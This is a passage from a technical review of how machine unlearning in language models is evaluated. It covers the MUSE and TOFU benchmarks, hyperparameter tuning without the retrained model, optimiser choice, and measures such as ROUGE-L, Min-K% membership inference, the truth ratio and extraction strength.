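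Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO had destroyed the model by the first check. On Books, 17 updates at 10⁻⁵ can move a weight by at most about 0.00017, a seventh of the maximum for the fine-tuning that produced the target model. During those updates, the score for reciting the novels fell from 99.8 to zero, so at some point it must have been close to the retrained model's 14.3. Utility at that point could have been anywhere between 66.9 and zero. Checking every two or three updates might have found a brief stage close to the retrained model, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU. The published zeros show that a full epoch is too long at this learning rate, but not that the methods cannot work.

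The rule also selects the first version that fails the utility test instead of the last one that passes, so any method that stops early will always have lower utility than the retrained model. Only the size of the drop in utility is informative.

On News, the target model starts only 0.2 points above the threshold, while the retrained model's score is uncertain by almost five points in either direction, so chance could determine when a run crosses the threshold. On Books, the target model starts 7.6 points below the threshold, so the condition holds before unlearning begins. Every method should have stopped after one epoch unless it first raised utility above 74.5, yet the two methods with a KL penalty ran for four and five epochs. This is hard to explain, because the penalty keeps the model close to the target model, which scores 66.9. The epoch counts for News are odd too, because the rule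 as described implies that three methods kept utility at 55.0 or higher for nine epochs and then all lost about 10 points or more in the tenth. Lee and colleagues may have applied a somewhat different rule from the one in the paper.

Nobody could use this rule in practice, because a company that had the retrained model would release it instead of unlearning. A threshold based on the target model's own utility avoids this problem. For another part of their study, Dorna and colleagues discarded unlearned models that had lost more than 20% of their utility. On MUSE, that limit would require a utility of at least 53.5 on Books and 44.2 on News. None of the six methods in the table would pass on Books, and only the two with a KL penalty would pass on News.

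Later results on the same benchmark suggest that the settings can make a large difference. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried six combinations of settings for each method on Books and chose among versions saved after each of ten epochs. Gradient ascent with retain training reached a utility of 28.6, compared with 10.7 in Lee and colleagues' table. Both models scored zero on reciting the novels and answering questions about them, so the higher utility did not come from forgetting less. The two teams used different software, which may account for part of the difference.

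### Tuning without the retrained model

Dorna and colleagues gave each method its own search. They compared eight methods on removing 20 TOFU authors from Llama 3.2 1B and allotted 27 trials to each. Besides NPO, RMU and gradient ascent with retain training (GradDiff), the comparison included:

- SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no copy of the target model and corrects for the length of the answer
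- IdkNLL and IdkDPO, which train the model to say "I don't know"
- AltPO, which trains it to give plausible false answers
- UNDIAL, which lowers the raw scores of the trained tokens and has the model imitate the result

| Methods | Learning rates | Other settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, IdkNLL | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5×10⁻⁵ | Retain weight 1, 2, 5 or 10 | 20 |
| NPO, IdkDPO, AltPO | 1, 2 and 5×10⁻⁵ | Retain weight 1, 2 or 5; β 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 | 27 |
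| RMU | 1, 2 and 5×10⁻⁵ | Vector length 1, 10 or 100; layer 6, 11 or 16 | 27 |
| SimNPO | 1, 2 and 5×10⁻⁵ | Three settings with two values each | 24 |
| UNDIAL | 1×10⁻⁵, 1×10⁻⁴ and 3×10⁻⁴ | Retain weight 1, 2 or 5; β 3, 10 or 30 | 27 |

The listed values give fewer than 27 combinations for three of the methods, but the budgets are still close to equal.

To choose among the trials, Dorna and colleagues combined a forgetting score F and a utility score U, both between 0 and 1, in a harmonic mean:

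H = 2FU / (F + U)

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a method cannot score well by leaving the model untouched or by destroying it. They consider it acceptable to tune on the forget set, since a developer knows exactly which texts to remove. They left out the privacy scores, which measure whether membership inference gives the same results on the unlearned model as on the retrained one. Those scores require the retrained model and a hold-out set from the same source as the forget set, and a developer would normally have neither.

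The reason is sound, but leaving privacy out changes which models the search selects. The table shows the selected version of each of four methods. The last two columns give the harmonic mean without and with the privacy score.

| | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
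| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Including the privacy score moves GradDiff from first to last of the eight methods and SimNPO from sixth to first. The retrained model has a forgetting score of only 0.31, because it can still guess some of the answers. This gives it a selection score of 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods. Selecting by this score would therefore have favoured a model that had forgotten too much over an exact copy of the retrained model.

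The final ranking therefore penalises methods for something the tuning encouraged. A different setting of GradDiff or NPO might have had a much better privacy score, but the search did not select for privacy. SimNPO may have ranked first partly because none of its 24 combinations of settings produced much more forgetting without a loss of utility. Dorna and colleagues consider it an open question which scores researchers should use for tuning.

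A fine-tune-first experiment includes a retrained model, so researchers can report two results for each method. One uses settings that a developer could have found without the retrained model, and the other uses the settings that bring the unlearned model closest to the retrained one. A large gap means that the method can imitate retraining, but that a developer would have difficulty finding the settings to do it.

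### What tuning costs and how well settings transfer

Yang and colleagues measured how much of the work of unlearning is tuning. One run on 20 TOFU authors with Llama 3.2 1B took about 10 GPU-minutes for GradDiff and 20 for NPO. Computing all the evaluation scores took about 2.7 minutes, and computing one took three seconds. They needed up to seven runs to find good settings for a method, then another six after changing the model or the dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, seven runs took 4.8 GPU-hours for GradDiff and 8.4 for NPO. These amounts are modest for a research group, but a company would have to repeat the tuning for each new model.

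The training loss gives little help in choosing settings. Yang and colleagues compared it with a measure of the distance from an ideal result,

D = 100 · √( F² + (1 − R)² )

where F and R are the model's extraction strength on the forget set and the retain set. Extraction strength is high if the model can complete an answer after seeing only a small part of it, so a low D means that the forget set is gone and the retain set is intact. As the weights moved away from the target model, the training loss changed steadily in one direction, while D first improved and then got worse. Someone watching only the loss would see no sign that the best point had passed.

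Settings that suit one model can be too strong for another. With the same settings, Qwen2.5 1.5B was more prone to forgetting too much than Llama 3.2 1B. Yang and colleagues generally found good values faster when they started from old settings than when they started from scratch. But an evaluator who copies old settings without a new search risks testing how well the settings transfer rather than how well the method works.

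Yang and colleagues also found a way to save runs. If w₀ stands for the weights of the target model and w₁ for those of the unlearned model, they test mixtures of the two,

w(t) = w₀ + t · (w₁ − w₀)

with t between 0 and 1. If a run has gone too far, a smaller t takes back part of the change, much as an earlier stopping point would. Each mixture costs one evaluation and no training. Their procedure narrows down the best t by repeated halving, then mixes in a second unlearned model in the same way. For GradDiff on Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the cost from 4.8 to 1.5 GPU-hours. A combined score for forgetting and retention rose from 6.2 to 7.2 out of 10, on a scale where the target model itself scores 5.3.

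Mixing cannot produce forgetting that neither run achieved. It also helps little after a collapse, because moving back towards the target model restores the forgotten text along with the lost abilities.

Yang and colleagues also tune the random seed, choosing among four. This is reasonable for a developer who needs one good model, but it is unsuitable for comparing methods because it means reporting each method's luckiest run. It also favours methods whose results vary a lot, even though a developer should trust those methods least.

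### The optimiser

Researchers use AdamW in most language-model experiments without explaining the choice. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the loss functions fixed and varied the optimiser. To see how well the forgetting survives later changes to the weights, they tested the models again after a short relearning run and after 4-bit quantisation, a common way to shrink a model by storing each weight as one of 16 values.

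They found that cruder optimisers often gave more durable results. One of them, signAdam, computes the same direction as Adam but keeps only the sign for each weight:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − λ · sign(mₜ)

where mₜ is Adam's direction. Each weight moves by exactly λ, up or down. Zeroth-order optimisers are cruder still, because they never compute a gradient. They shift all the weights slightly in a random direction u, then the opposite way, and compare the two losses:

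ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ [ ( L(w + μuᵢ) − L(w − μuᵢ) ) / 2μ ] · uᵢ

Here q is the number of random directions and μ is the size of the shift. The estimate ĝ is noisy, but on average it equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, the mean of L over weights near w. The optimiser therefore tends towards weights where the forgetting persists after small random changes. Relearning changes the weights in a chosen direction rather than a random one, so this protects against it only indirectly.

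On MUSE, the gradient-based optimisers unlearned about equally well at first. After quantisation, much more of the forget set came back with Adam than with signAdam, and even more came back with Sophia, which also uses the curvature of the loss. After 100 steps of relearning on part of the Books forget set, the zeroth-order optimiser left the least forget-set content in the model, while signAdam was only occasionally better than Adam.

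The zeroth-order model had the lowest utility of all, so it may have resisted relearning because it was damaged, not because it had forgotten the text more thoroughly. Lang and colleagues' hybrid optimiser provides better evidence. It alternates between equal numbers of Adam and zeroth-order steps, for example 20 of each, and finishes with zeroth-order steps. On Books, it preserved the model's utility and made it more resistant to both relearning and quantisation than Adam did. It also did better than sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique designed to make unlearning more robust. Switching every 5, 20 or 100 steps made little difference, but resistance was weaker with only 10 zeroth-order steps for every 20 Adam steps.

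For quantisation, how far the weights move may matter as much as the type of optimiser. If a group of weights lies between −0.05 and 0.05, sixteen evenly spaced values across that range are about 0.0067 apart. Ten epochs on Books at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move a weight by at most about 0.0017, so most weights round to the same value as in the target model, and much of the unlearning disappears. Dorna and colleagues used models unlearned at 10⁻⁵ for their quantisation test because the effect is strongest at low learning rates. SignAdam moves every weight by the full λ at each step, whereas Adam often moves it less, so part of signAdam's advantage may come from larger changes. Comparing optimisers at equal distance from the target model would separate the effect of distance from that of the optimiser.

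In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) studied whether settings chosen for some forget sets also work for others. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In each of five runs, they removed a different random 10% of the training images. For each method, they chose the settings with the smallest average gap to retraining across all five selections. The strongest method, SFRon, still gave very different results across the selections, although all five were the same size and came from the same collection.

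They trace the instability to the gradients. SFRon alternates between steps on the forget set and steps on the retain set, and the forget gradients were much larger and more variable than the retain gradients. With plain gradient descent, a fixed learning rate turns a large gradient into a large step. Adam rescales the steps, which made the results more stable, but they still differed from those of the retrained model, especially in membership inference.

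The remaining problem concerns momentum, the running total of past gradients that most optimisers use to smooth their steps. If both kinds of step share one total m, each carries over part of the other:

m ← αm + g_forget, then m ← αm + g_retain

where α is the share of the old total that the optimiser keeps. A step meant to protect the retain set then still pushes partly in the direction of forgetting. Zhong and colleagues give each kind of step its own optimiser and its own total, which made SFRon both more stable and closer to retraining. They also prove that, for plain gradient descent with momentum, separate totals never raise the upper bound on how much the final weights vary. The proof assumes that the forget and retain gradients are almost uncorrelated, as they were in this experiment.

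Language-model experiments usually add the forget and retain losses and give AdamW the combined gradient, so the two sets share momentum and scaling. If the forget gradient for a weight is ten times as large as the retain gradient, it largely determines the scale by which AdamW divides both, and the retain set has little influence on the step. This may be one reason retain terms often fail to protect a model. Zhong and colleagues report that separate optimisers also help with language models.

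Their results on images also show a gap in the evidence on text. TOFU's standard task always removes the same 20 authors, and MUSE Books has a single forget set. A method's score on either may depend on settings that happen to suit those texts.

### A fair comparison

The following protocol avoids most of these problems.

1. Fix the selection score before the search, and use only information that a developer would have. A minimum utility relative to the target model is one option. Choose the settings on one forget set and report results on others.
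2. Give every method the same budget, and count the optimiser as one of its settings. An equal number of runs is only a rough measure of fairness. Yang and colleagues' listed values allow 36 combinations for GradDiff, including the seeds, but 324 for SatImp, a variant of gradient ascent with more settings. Seven runs cover about a fifth of the first search and 2% of the second.
3. Start with widely spaced learning rates for each method. If the best one is at the end of the range, extend the range and search again.
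4. Measure progress in updates instead of epochs. For gradient ascent and NPO, compute one quick forgetting score and one quick utility score every two or three updates at first, then less often once the scores change slowly.
5. Run the chosen settings again with at least three seeds and five forget sets, without further tuning. Report the average and the spread, including any runs that collapsed.
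6. Plot forgetting against utility for every version of the model tested during a run, and mark the target and retrained models on the same plot.

For NPO on Llama 3.2 1B, 27 search runs at Yang and colleagues' speed would take about nine GPU-hours, and 15 further runs would take about five. With TOFU, the same target model can be used for every forget set because it has learned all 200 authors. Only the retrained model must be trained again for each new forget set.

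The curves are most useful when methods differ in how aggressively they forget. A single point from each may show that one method forgot more and the other kept more utility, without showing which is better. Whole curves let a reader compare how much the two methods have forgotten at the same level of utility, and see whether either comes close to the retrained model at any point during unlearning. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much loss of utility the developer can accept.

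## Measuring how much of the content is gone

Measures of removal either compare the model's output with the original text or use the probabilities the model assigns to that text. The two kinds of measure can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Overlap with the original text

ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for checking automatic summaries, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has c words, the original n words and the model's text m words, then

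recall = c / n, precision = c / m, F1 = 2c / (m + n)

One TOFU answer is "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". If the model answers "She mainly writes in English", the shared series is "writes in English". With the hyphenated name counted as two words, c = 3, n = 14 and m = 5, so recall is 0.21 and F1 is 0.32. TOFU uses recall and MUSE uses F1, so their results are not on the same scale.

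MUSE applies ROUGE-L in two ways. The verbatim memorisation score gives the model f the first l tokens of each passage x in the forget set and compares its continuation with the real one:

VerbMem = average over passages of ROUGE-L( f(x₁ … x_l), x_{l+1} … )

The knowledge memorisation score compares its answers to questions q with the correct answers a:

KnowMem = average over questions of ROUGE-L( f(q), a )

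Both are usually multiplied by 100. For the question about Stuart McDonald's new position, the correct answer is the four-word phrase "The SNP's new treasurer". The response "Treasurer" is right but gets an F1 of only 2 · 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.40, while the wrong response "The party's new leader" gets 2 · 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.50. Scoring errors like these also affect the retrained model, which is another reason to compare scores with the retrained model's rather than with zero.

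On Books, the retrained model scores 14.3 for verbatim memorisation, probably mostly because any two passages of a novel share words such as "the" and "and" in the same order. It scores 28.9 for knowledge, probably partly because the wiki articles answer some of the questions. If a model scores exactly zero on both, its output shares almost no words with any passage or answer, which usually means that it no longer writes normal text.

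Li and colleagues, in their work on the squeezing of probability into paraphrases, show that low word overlap can mislead both when a model produces nonsense and when it still gives the content in other words. After gradient ascent, a small Llama model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always", and scored a perfect zero on word overlap, probability of the right answer and truth ratio (explained below). The paraphrase about Hsiao Yun-Hwa survived NPO, yet word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the truth-ratio score from 0.63 to 0.34.

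To find out how common this is, they had another language model rate how close the answers were in meaning to the original ones. The answers after NPO were much closer to the originals than the retrained model's answers, and almost as close as the target model's own most likely paraphrases. This kind of judge catches both failures if it also rates whether the answer is normal language. It can make mistakes, so it helps to check a sample of its ratings by hand, as Rezaei and colleagues did for RESTOR.

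### Membership inference and the privacy score

A model that no longer recites a text may still find it suspiciously familiar. To detect this, Lee and colleagues use Min-K% Prob, a membership inference test from 2023 that considers only the k% of tokens in a passage that the model finds least likely. If E is the set of those tokens, the score is

s(x) = −(1/|E|) · Σ_{i∈E} log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; w)

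The original test has no minus sign. The plots for MUSE include one, so unfamiliar text gets a high score. Suppose a passage has ten tokens and k is 20, so only the two least likely tokens count. A model trained on the passage might give them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, for a score of 1.15. A model that has never seen it might give them 0.02 and 0.01, for a score of 4.26. The test ignores the easy tokens because models predict them well whether or not they have seen the passage.

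The next step is to compare the forget set with the hold-out set by computing the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random forget passage scores higher than a random hold-out passage. If three forget passages score 1.2, 1.5 and 3.9 and three hold-out passages score 3.4, 4.0 and 4.4, the forget passage is higher in only one of the nine pairs (3.9 against 3.4), so the AUC is 0.11. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the two sets. In MUSE, successful detection gives an AUC near 0, whereas papers on membership inference usually define the AUC the other way round, so that successful detection gives a value near 1.

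The privacy leakage score is the relative difference from the retrained model:

PrivLeak = 100% · (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

On News, the retrained model has an AUC of 0.47, which gives the following scores:

| AUC of the unlearned model | Calculation | Privacy score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | (0.00 − 0.47) / 0.47 | −100% | Every forget passage is more familiar than every hold-out passage: under-unlearning |
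| 0.47 | (0.47 − 0.47) / 0.47 | 0% | Same as the retrained model |
| 0.70 | (0.70 − 0.47) / 0.47 | +49% | Forget passages tend to be stranger than hold-out passages: over-unlearning |
| 1.00 | (1.00 − 0.47) / 0.47 | +113% | Every forget passage is stranger than every hold-out passage |

Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and +5%, which on News means an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.49. A model with an AUC of 0.50, on which the attack is no better than guessing, would narrowly fail. They give confidence intervals for the memorisation scores but not for this score, so some close cases may pass or fail by chance.

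### Results for eight methods in 2024

The scores below come from the second version of the MUSE paper, because the first version labels over- and under-unlearning inconsistently in places. The second version still mislabels one result, listing WHP on News as under-unlearning although its score of +109.6% indicates over-unlearning.

| | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: privacy | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: privacy |
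|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0% |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5% |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2% |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | +24.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3% |
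| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8% |
| NPO, KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% |
| WHP, MUSE version | 19.7 | 21.2 | +109.6% | 18.0 | 55.7 | +56.5% |

No method matches the retrained model on all three measures for either corpus. The two methods with a KL penalty come closest, on Books. Their knowledge scores differ from the retrained model's by no more than chance could explain, and their verbatim scores are only two or three points too high, but their privacy scores are around −40%.

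The measures can disagree widely, as they do for NPO with retain training. On News, the unlearned model recites almost nothing (1.2, against 20.8 for the retrained model), yet it answers questions about the articles far better than the retrained model does (54.6 against 33.1). In the membership test, the articles appear much too unfamiliar to the model. The method therefore overshoots on verbatim memorisation and privacy but leaves too much knowledge in place. On Books, WHP similarly lowers the recitation score to 18.0 but leaves the knowledge score at 55.7, close to the target model's 59.4.

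With a KL penalty on News, recitation drops by more than half, but the AUC is still only 0.02, so the membership test can pick out nearly every forgotten article. An evaluator who measured only recitation would have missed this.

Plain gradient ascent gets the best privacy score on News, but the resulting model is useless. Its AUC is 0.50, presumably because it assigns about equally low probability to all text. A good privacy score therefore means little unless the model still works. Lower memorisation scores always count as better, so only the privacy score penalises a method for unlearning too much.

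### When the hold-out set differs from the forget set

The privacy scores for Books look odd. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO wiped out all recitation and all correct answers, yet their scores of about −25% count as under-unlearning. The likely cause is the hold-out set. Lee and colleagues note that differences between it and the forget set can move the retrained model's AUC away from 0.5. They do not report this AUC for Books, but other scores help to estimate it. WHP scored +56.5%, and an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the retrained model's AUC is at most 1/1.565, or about 0.64. If the two broken models do not distinguish the sets, their AUC is about 0.5, and a score of −25% implies a retrained AUC of about 0.67, just above that limit.

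The retrained model thus probably predicts the forget set somewhat less well than the hold-out set, even though it has undergone no unlearning. Dividing by its AUC corrects for this only when the difference affects the unlearned model in the same way. It does not affect a broken model in that way, so a broken model gets a negative score even if no trace of the novels remains. Publishing the AUC of both models alongside the privacy score would make such cases easy to spot.

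TOFU originally had no hold-out set. To add privacy scores to it, Dorna and colleagues generated one with the same version of GPT-4 and the same prompts that Maini and colleagues had used to create the dataset. This works for invented text, but no second sample from the same source exists for a real series of novels.

### Scores from 2026

In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) had a small language model write loss functions for unlearning. Their program trained a model with each loss, kept the losses that scored best and had the language model revise them. Each run tested 65 losses. They compared the best one with established methods on MUSE. Their NPO results are so close to those reported in 2024 for NPO with retain training that they probably include retain training too.

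| | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: privacy | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0% | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +20.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.1% |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.3 | +108.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Task vectors | 77.4 | 58.8 | −100.0% | 99.3 | 35.6 | −83.8% |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | +108.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −31.2% |
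| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | +72.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −19.8% |
| EvoMU | 18.6 | 51.2 | +4.4% | 0.0 | 7.3 | −27.3% |

On News, EvoMU is the first method in either table to come close to the retrained model in both recitation and privacy while still producing usable text. But its knowledge score is 18 points too high, so it removes the articles' wording better than their content. On Books, it forgets much more than retraining would.

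EvoMU also had an advantage over the other methods because its search chose losses by their scores on the benchmark. A loss found on TOFU did badly when applied unchanged to MUSE. On News, its privacy score was −99.8%. On Books, the model answered questions about as well as the retrained model (28.2 against 28.9) but still scored 40.0 for reciting the novels.

### Truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's truth ratio compares the probability of a right answer with that of wrong answers in the same form. For a question q, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase ã of the right answer and five false versions â. To make long and short answers comparable, Maini and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, P(a|q)^(1/|a|), where |a| is the number of tokens. The ratio is

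R = [ average over the false answers of P(â|q)^(1/|â|) ] / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|)

A low R means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones, and an R near 1 means that it gives them about the same probability. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrased true answer and one of the false answers are identical except that the first ends in "Historical Fiction" and the second in "Romance".

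Suppose every version has ten tokens and only the last one differs. The model gives the nine shared tokens a probability of 0.9 each, the true genre 0.8 and each false genre 0.01. The geometric mean is 0.89 for the true answer and 0.57 for the false ones, so R = 0.65. The model gives the true genre 80 times the probability of any other, yet R is not very far from 1, its value if all the genres were equally probable. The shared tokens reduce the difference between the means, and the reduction is greater in longer answers.

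For this reason a single value of R is hard to interpret, and Maini and colleagues compare whole distributions instead. They compute R for every question in the forget set, for the unlearned model and the retrained one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = maximum over r of | F_unlearned(r) − F_retrained(r) |

where F(r) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most r. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 is good, and one below 0.05 means that the test can tell the models apart. When Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained without 10% of them, the p-value was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

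They considered using plain probabilities, but two retrained models that differ only in their random seed can give different probabilities to the same answers. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition use a stricter approach that compares the outputs for each example across more than 500 copies of the model. This would take far too much computation with language models.

A p-value also depends on the number of questions. The smallest TOFU forget set has 40 and the largest has 400. A gap of D = 0.10 gives a p-value of about 0.99 with 40 questions and about 0.04 with 400. Two models that imitate retraining equally well can therefore get different verdicts on different forget sets, so forget quality is comparable only between runs on the same set. A high value is also weak evidence when there are few questions, because the test would miss a moderate difference. A low value on the 40-question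 set requires a large gap. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama 2 7B got above 0.01 on that set, which covers two authors, and this corresponds to a gap of more than about 0.36.

The test can also miss errors because it compares the two collections of ratios without pairing them by question. A model that retains information about one author, but for which unlearning went too far on another, could have nearly the same distribution of ratios as the retrained model.

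### Extraction strength and exact memorisation

To compute extraction strength for an answer of |y| tokens, let k be the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model writes all the remaining ones correctly:

ES = 1 − k / |y|

If a model can finish a ten-token answer after seeing two tokens, ES is 0.8. If it needs nine, ES is 0.1.

Exact memorisation, a more lenient measure, is the share of positions at which the model's most likely next token is correct, given the correct tokens before it. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives an example with nine tokens from a TOFU answer about an author's parents. After unlearning, the model still predicts six of the nine, for a score of 0.67, but it misses "florist", "game" and "developer", the only tokens that contain the facts. If "developer" comes last, extraction strength is zero, because the model cannot finish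 the answer correctly from any opening.

Shkabrii and colleagues subtract a baseline for lucky guesses. If X is the true next token and X̂ the model's prediction, the baseline is

EM⊥ = Σᵥ Pr(X̂ = v) · Pr(X = v)

summed over all tokens v. This is the score that the model's predictions would get against tokens drawn at random from the forget set, and on TOFU it is only about 0.01. It is too low as a reference for forgetting, because a model that knows English but not the author can work out from the context that "was" often precedes "a". The retrained model's exact memorisation includes such predictions.

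Extraction strength needs less correction of this kind. Batorski and Swoboda report results for removing 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B, converted here so that higher values mean more remaining knowledge:

| | Word overlap | Probability of the answer | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Retrained model | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
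| SimNPO | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| EvoMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The retrained model completes almost no answers exactly, although it gets more than a third of the words right. The target and retrained models are therefore further apart on extraction strength than on word overlap. The measures again disagree about NPO, which has forgotten too much according to the first two and slightly too little according to the third. Batorski and Swoboda rank methods higher the lower these scores are, so EvoMU comes first partly because its scores are well below the retrained model's.

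### Testing on the questions used for unlearning

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* tested models that process images to measure how much reusing the unlearning examples in a test, as TOFU does, exaggerates forgetting. For each concept, the researchers applied unlearning methods to one group of examples, then tested the models on both those examples and new ones. In a representative run, accuracy on the forget set was clearly lower for the examples used in unlearning than for new examples of the same concepts, so a benchmark without new examples would have overstated forgetting.

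The gap was much larger for questions with an image than for questions in text alone, because a landmark can appear from many angles and in many settings. According to the paper, testing on the training examples may still be adequate when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number. By the same reasoning, MUSE can test recitation on the passages used for unlearning, because those are what the model should stop reciting. TOFU tests facts, so it needs reworded questions like those of Dorna and colleagues.

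### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues compared twelve measures in OpenUnlearning. One part of the comparison used the 60 models from the section on fine-tuning to test each measure's faithfulness, which is how often it ranks an informed model above an uninformed one.

The other part tests whether a good result survives changes to the weights. Dorna and colleagues started with about 400 unlearned models. For each measure, they kept those that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and that the measure classified as having forgotten. They then made two changes. Storing the weights in 4 bits adds no knowledge, so a measure of remaining knowledge should not go up:

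Q = min( score before / score after, 1 )

If the score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, Q is 0.5. (With the paper's own definitions of its symbols, the printed fraction is upside down and would reward a rise.) The second change was one epoch of training on the forget set, for the unlearned and the retrained model alike:

R = min( rise in the retrained model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1 )

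If the unlearned model's score rises by 0.4 and the retrained model's by 0.2, R is 0.5. The unlearned model regained the content faster than the retrained model learned it for the first time, so the measure probably missed some remaining knowledge. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to 4-bit storage (Q) | Robustness to relearning (R) | Overall |
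|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, zlib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
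| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Word overlap after "Sure, here is the answer:" | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength performed best, as it had in an earlier comparison of four measures that Dorna and colleagues cite. The truth ratio was modified here to be the probability of the true paraphrase divided by the sum of the probabilities of the true and false answers. It was the best at recognising informed models but did badly after relearning. The probability of a paraphrased answer showed the reverse pattern. Its high robustness is less impressive than it looks. Even a measure with a constant value would be perfectly robust, because a measure that reacts weakly to knowledge also reacts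 weakly when that knowledge returns.

Most of the membership tests detected informed models about as well as the truth ratio did, but storing the weights in 4 bits often changed the tests' results. A privacy score for a full-precision model may therefore not apply to the compressed version that a company releases.

The measures ranked below second place have similar scores, and all the results come from one model with 1 billion weights and one dataset of short answers. Extraction strength may work less well on long passages of prose, where a single wrong token near the end lowers the score almost to zero. It is a good main measure for an experiment like TOFU if the experimenters reword the questions and report the retrained model's score next to each result. It cannot replace a membership test when the goal is untraining, because a model that can no longer complete any of the answers can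 still respond differently to the forget set than to text it has never seen.

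## Measuring what else was damaged

Unlearning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The damage is usually worst on material similar to the forget set, so evaluators test the texts to be kept and related knowledge from pretraining, as well as general ability and fluency.

### Three circles in TOFU

TOFU has test sets at three distances from the forget set. The retain set contains questions about the other invented authors, Real Authors contains questions about writers who exist, and World Facts covers general knowledge. On each set, Maini and colleagues compute three scores between 0 and 1:

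- Word overlap with the right answer (ROUGE-L recall).
- The probability of the right answer. On the retain set this is the geometric mean over its tokens. The other two sets are multiple-choice, so there it is the right answer's share of the probability of all the options, P(a₁|q) / Σᵢ P(aᵢ|q).
- max(0, 1 − R), where R is the truth ratio. A stronger preference for the true answer raises this score.

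Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers:

utility = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

If eight of the nine scores are 0.9 and the other is 0.05, their ordinary average is 0.81 but their harmonic mean is 0.31, so a collapse on one set clearly lowers utility. The drawback is that truth-ratio scores can be low even for a healthy model, which limits how high utility can go. In the example of Carmen Montenegro's genre, a model that strongly preferred the right answer still had R = 0.65, for a score of only 0.35. With three truth-ratio scores like that and the other six scores at 0.95, utility is 0.60. A healthy model can therefore have a utility of 0.60, and the figure is hard to interpret without the target model's utility for comparison.

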